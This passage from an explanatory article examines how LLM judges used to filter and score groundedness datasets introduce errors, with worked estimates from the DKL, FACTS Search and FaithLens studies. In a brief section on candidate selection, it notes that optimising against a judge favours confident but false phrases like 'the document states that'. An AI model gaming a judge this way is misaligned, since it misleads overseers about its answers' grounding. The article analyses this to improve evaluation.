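A further experiment tested whether extra detail caused the rejections. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened 138 correct answers by deleting words, and people checked that the core answer remained. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Extra detail therefore explains many of the rejections, but something else caused the rest.

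Most of GPT-5.4's 381 "errors" may be correct groundedness labels. Claude Opus 4.7's much lower count could be a weakness in a groundedness judge, because its instructions were to reject true additions that the reference didn't support. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so their data can't settle this. Conversely, a detector trained on labels for factual correctness would learn to pass true statements that the source doesn't support.

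Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers state which criterion their labels target and that the human labels used to check a judge follow the same criterion.

### Which supported answers get lost

Filters are more likely to discard some kinds of supported answer than others, so filtering changes the mix of answers in a dataset as well as making it smaller.

The strict rule is more likely to reject a supported answer when the answer is long. If a judge passes 97% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it keeps 97% of supported answers that make one claim but only 54% of those that make 20. If a collection had equal numbers of each, 64% of the answers kept would be short. Valjakka and colleagues found a related pattern with the factual prompt. Their three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete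 answers of 96 tokens or more. Those disagreements include missed errors as well as false rejections. Some may be the annotator's mistakes, since long answers are harder for people too.

Filtering can also remove answers that draw fair inferences from the source, because judges sometimes reject anything the text doesn't state outright. The remaining answers would then contain fewer inferences and a larger share of close paraphrase. A model trained on them might become more cautious or copy more, and a groundedness score wouldn't show the change.

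In specialised subjects, a filter may shrink the data without cleaning it much. The best systems reach a balanced accuracy of about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists. At that accuracy, a judge's pass rate is only 20 percentage points higher for supported answers than for unsupported ones.

The unsupported answers that remain after filtering are also a biased sample. If a judge tends to pass true background facts that the source doesn't mention, most of the remaining errors will be of that kind. A model probably learns such a consistent pattern more easily than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

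A developer can look for these effects by comparing the kept and discarded answers by length, subject and type of question. If the judge rejected some types more often, having people label a few dozen discarded answers of each type would show whether the higher rejection rates were justified.

### Choosing among many candidates

Some pipelines generate several answers to each question and keep one that the judge passes. This can undo most of the filtering. Suppose the model always gives a supported answer to 344 questions and always gives an unsupported one to another 62. GPT-4o passes an unsupported answer 32% of the time. If the pipeline tries up to eight answers per question and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsupported answer passes is

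1 − 0.68⁸ = 0.95.

The final dataset would contain about 344 supported and 59 unsupported answers, so 15% would be unsupported, the same as with no filter. In practice the judge's errors on similar answers will overlap, so the result should be better, but every extra attempt still gives an unsupported answer another chance to pass.

Picking the highest-scoring answer causes a similar problem. Treat the judge's score as true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and measure everything from its average. The expected quality of an answer with a given score is

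score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance).

If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average answer is judging error, and the other half is real.

Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a phrase that earns an undeserved top score, such as a confident but false "the document states that". A developer who keeps one random answer per question will keep an answer with the phrase 1% of the time. If the developer instead picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, at least one candidate will contain the phrase 63% of the time, and the developer will choose it whenever it outscores the answers without the phrase. Training a model directly to raise the judge's score also favours such phrases.

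### Filtering and evaluating with the same judge

If a judge filters a dataset and then scores the answers it kept, nearly all of them pass. In the FACTS example, GPT-4o would label close to 100% of the kept answers as supported, when the true share was 93%.

The circularity is harder to see when the judge scores a model trained on the filtered data. Suppose 80% of the model's answers are supported both before and after training, but the training examples have led it to make unsupported claims that the judge tends to miss. If the judge's false-pass rate on the model's answers rises from 32% to 50%, the model's measured groundedness rises by 3.6 points even though its actual groundedness has not changed.

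Evaluating the trained model with an unrelated judge helps only if that judge doesn't share these errors, so people should also label a sample of the model's answers.

### The DKL test-set filter

In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) tested a way of adding the contents of new documents to a model's weights. Their test questions came from two IBM technical manuals, and many of the question–answer pairs were vague or incomplete. In one pair, the question was about a program's memory and processor use, and the answer was "Not specified".

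Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers kept only the pairs that scored 10. That cut one test set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. Three experts reviewed 50 pairs from each set and found 24 of the 100 ill-formed. The filter removed 17 of those 24 (about 71%). With so few ill-formed pairs in the sample, the filter's true removal rate for such pairs could be from about 50% to 90%.

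Bhushan and colleagues don't report how many good pairs the filter discarded, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If the filter removed the same share of the reviewed pairs as of the full test sets, it discarded about 29 of the 100. Seventeen of these were ill-formed, so the other 12 or so came from the 76 good pairs. The filter seems useful, but about 7 of the 71 remaining pairs, or 10%, would still be ill-formed.

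The judge saw the question and answer without the manual, so the filter also didn't test groundedness. The judge could recognise a vague answer but could only guess whether a specific command was right.

Llama 3.3 70B, a model closely related to the filter, then scored the models' answers against the reference answers. Its verdicts matched the human majority on 84% of the 76 answers written without retrieved passages and 97% of the 35 written with them. This agreement is reassuring about the scoring, although both samples are small.

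### The critic in FACTS Search

FACTS Search, part of the same benchmark suite as FACTS Grounding, tests how well models answer questions with a search engine. For one of its four subsets, Gemini wrote questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Cheng and colleagues used an automated critic to remove questions that made no sense on their own and answers that weren't strictly grounded in those articles. They then removed every question that Gemini could answer with ordinary web search.

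Removing easy questions also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and Gemini correctly answers 70% of the other 950. Gemini will rarely match a wrong reference answer, so the filter keeps roughly all 50 bad questions as "hard", along with 285 good ones. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 15%.

Human review is therefore especially important after such a filter, and FACTS Search used a strict review process. Three people independently checked whether each answer was correct, was the only correct answer, and was likely to stay correct for five years. A question stayed in the dataset only if all three reviewers said yes on every point. If each reviewer independently accepted a wrong answer 20% of the time, fewer than 1% of wrong answers would get through.

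The reviewers used Google to check the answers, so they tested whether each answer was true, not whether the critic had judged its grounding correctly. They also saw only questions that the critic had passed, so their labels can't be used to count the good questions it had rejected.

After the human review, Cheng and colleagues also removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That model has the lowest search score of the 15 on the leaderboard, at 60.0%. The filter may explain part of this, since it removed questions the model was known to get right. For FACTS Parametric, another benchmark in the suite, they avoided this problem by selecting hard questions with five open-weight models instead of the commercial models they planned to rank.

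### Training on filtered data

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect unsupported claims and explain its verdicts. They started with about 52,000 public examples, each with a document, a claim and an existing label. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think judged every claim and wrote an explanation, and three filters then reduced the set to about 28,000 examples.

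The first filter dropped an example if DeepSeek's verdict differed from the existing label. The second kept an explanation only if reading it made the model to be trained more confident in the correct label. For the third, which was meant to ensure variety, the researchers grouped similar examples, took one from the centre of each group, and kept a new example only if showing it to the model helped with at least half of these central examples.

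| Training data | Average macro-F1 on 12 datasets | Standard deviation between datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All three filters | 86.4 | 4.6 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Without the variety filter | 85.0 | 6.4 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 6.7 |

Filtering added 5.2 points even though it removed nearly half of the examples. The trained model also scored higher than the judge, DeepSeek, which reached 84.4, so a judge's accuracy doesn't necessarily limit the accuracy of a model trained on data the judge has filtered.

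One reason may be that the label filter combines two sources of information. Suppose 10% of the existing labels are wrong, the judge is wrong on 15% of claims, and their errors are independent. They agree on 78% of claims, and only 1.9% of those labels are wrong. If the judge repeats half of the labelling mistakes, 5.9% are wrong. The filter also discards correctly labelled claims that the judge gets wrong, which are often the hard ones. Si and colleagues make the same point about easy examples, and it was one reason for the variety filter.

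An experiment on a different task suggests that filtering helps. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training a model to delegate work to other AI agents and to give each one access only to the files and tools it needs. A judge kept 2,871 of 4,413 example runs. The model trained on these completed 56.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.2% for one trained on randomly chosen runs and 45.0% for the original model. The comparison with random selection separates the effect of better examples from that of having fewer. The researchers checked the judge only against another model, which agreed with it on 91 of 100 runs.

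Neither study included a model trained on human-filtered data. In *FaithLens*, people rated the quality of 120 explanations, not the filter's decisions. Experiments that compare judge-filtered, human-filtered and unfiltered data seem to be rare. The evidence so far suggests that filtering with a judge can be better than not filtering, but it doesn't show how much the judge's mistakes reduce performance. A useful experiment would train models on the same number of examples from each of the three kinds of data and have people label the models' answers.

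### Soft labels, abstention and human review

A developer can replace each verdict with the probability that the answer is supported. In the FACTS example, that probability is 285/305, or 0.93, for an answer the judge passed and 59/101, or 0.58, for one it rejected. A rejected answer is still more likely than not to be supported, and labelling it "unsupported" would lose that information. In the collection where half the answers are unsupported, the probabilities would be 0.72 and 0.20. Because they vary with the data, the developer has to estimate them from human labels on similar data.

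A detector trained on such a soft label q pays the penalty

−q × log(m) − (1 − q) × log(1 − m),

where m is the detector's own probability that the answer is supported. The penalty is lowest when m equals q, so the detector learns to be less sure where the judge is often wrong. Two values are a crude summary, however. Votes from several judges can give a finer scale, but an error that all of them share will still produce a confidently wrong label.

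Letting the judge abstain is simpler. In FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues added an "unknown" grade for answers that the grader couldn't confidently match to the reference, and found that this made the remaining grades more accurate. A developer building a training set can drop the uncertain cases, but these are likely to include many of the inferential and specialised answers that filtering already makes scarce, so it is better to have people grade at least some of them.

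Which answers people should read depends on whether the goal is a larger, more varied dataset or a cleaner one. If people read all 101 rejected answers in the FACTS example and labelled them correctly, they would recover 59 supported ones. The dataset would be larger and more varied but only slightly cleaner, because 20 of its 364 answers (5.5%) would still be unsupported. To remove those 20, people would have to read the 305 answers that passed, about 15 for every error they found.

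A second judge can shorten the search. If it had the same error rates as the first but made its errors independently, it would reject about 62 of the 305 answers. People reading only those 62 would find 13 or 14 of the 20 unsupported answers and restore the 49 supported ones, leaving about 2% of the remaining answers unsupported. If the second judge caught only seven of the 20 because it tended to miss the same answers as the first, about 4% would be unsupported.

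Whatever the method, people should also label a random sample of the finished dataset. This measures the remaining error without relying on error rates from another collection. With 200 labels and a true unsupported share of 6.6%, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points.
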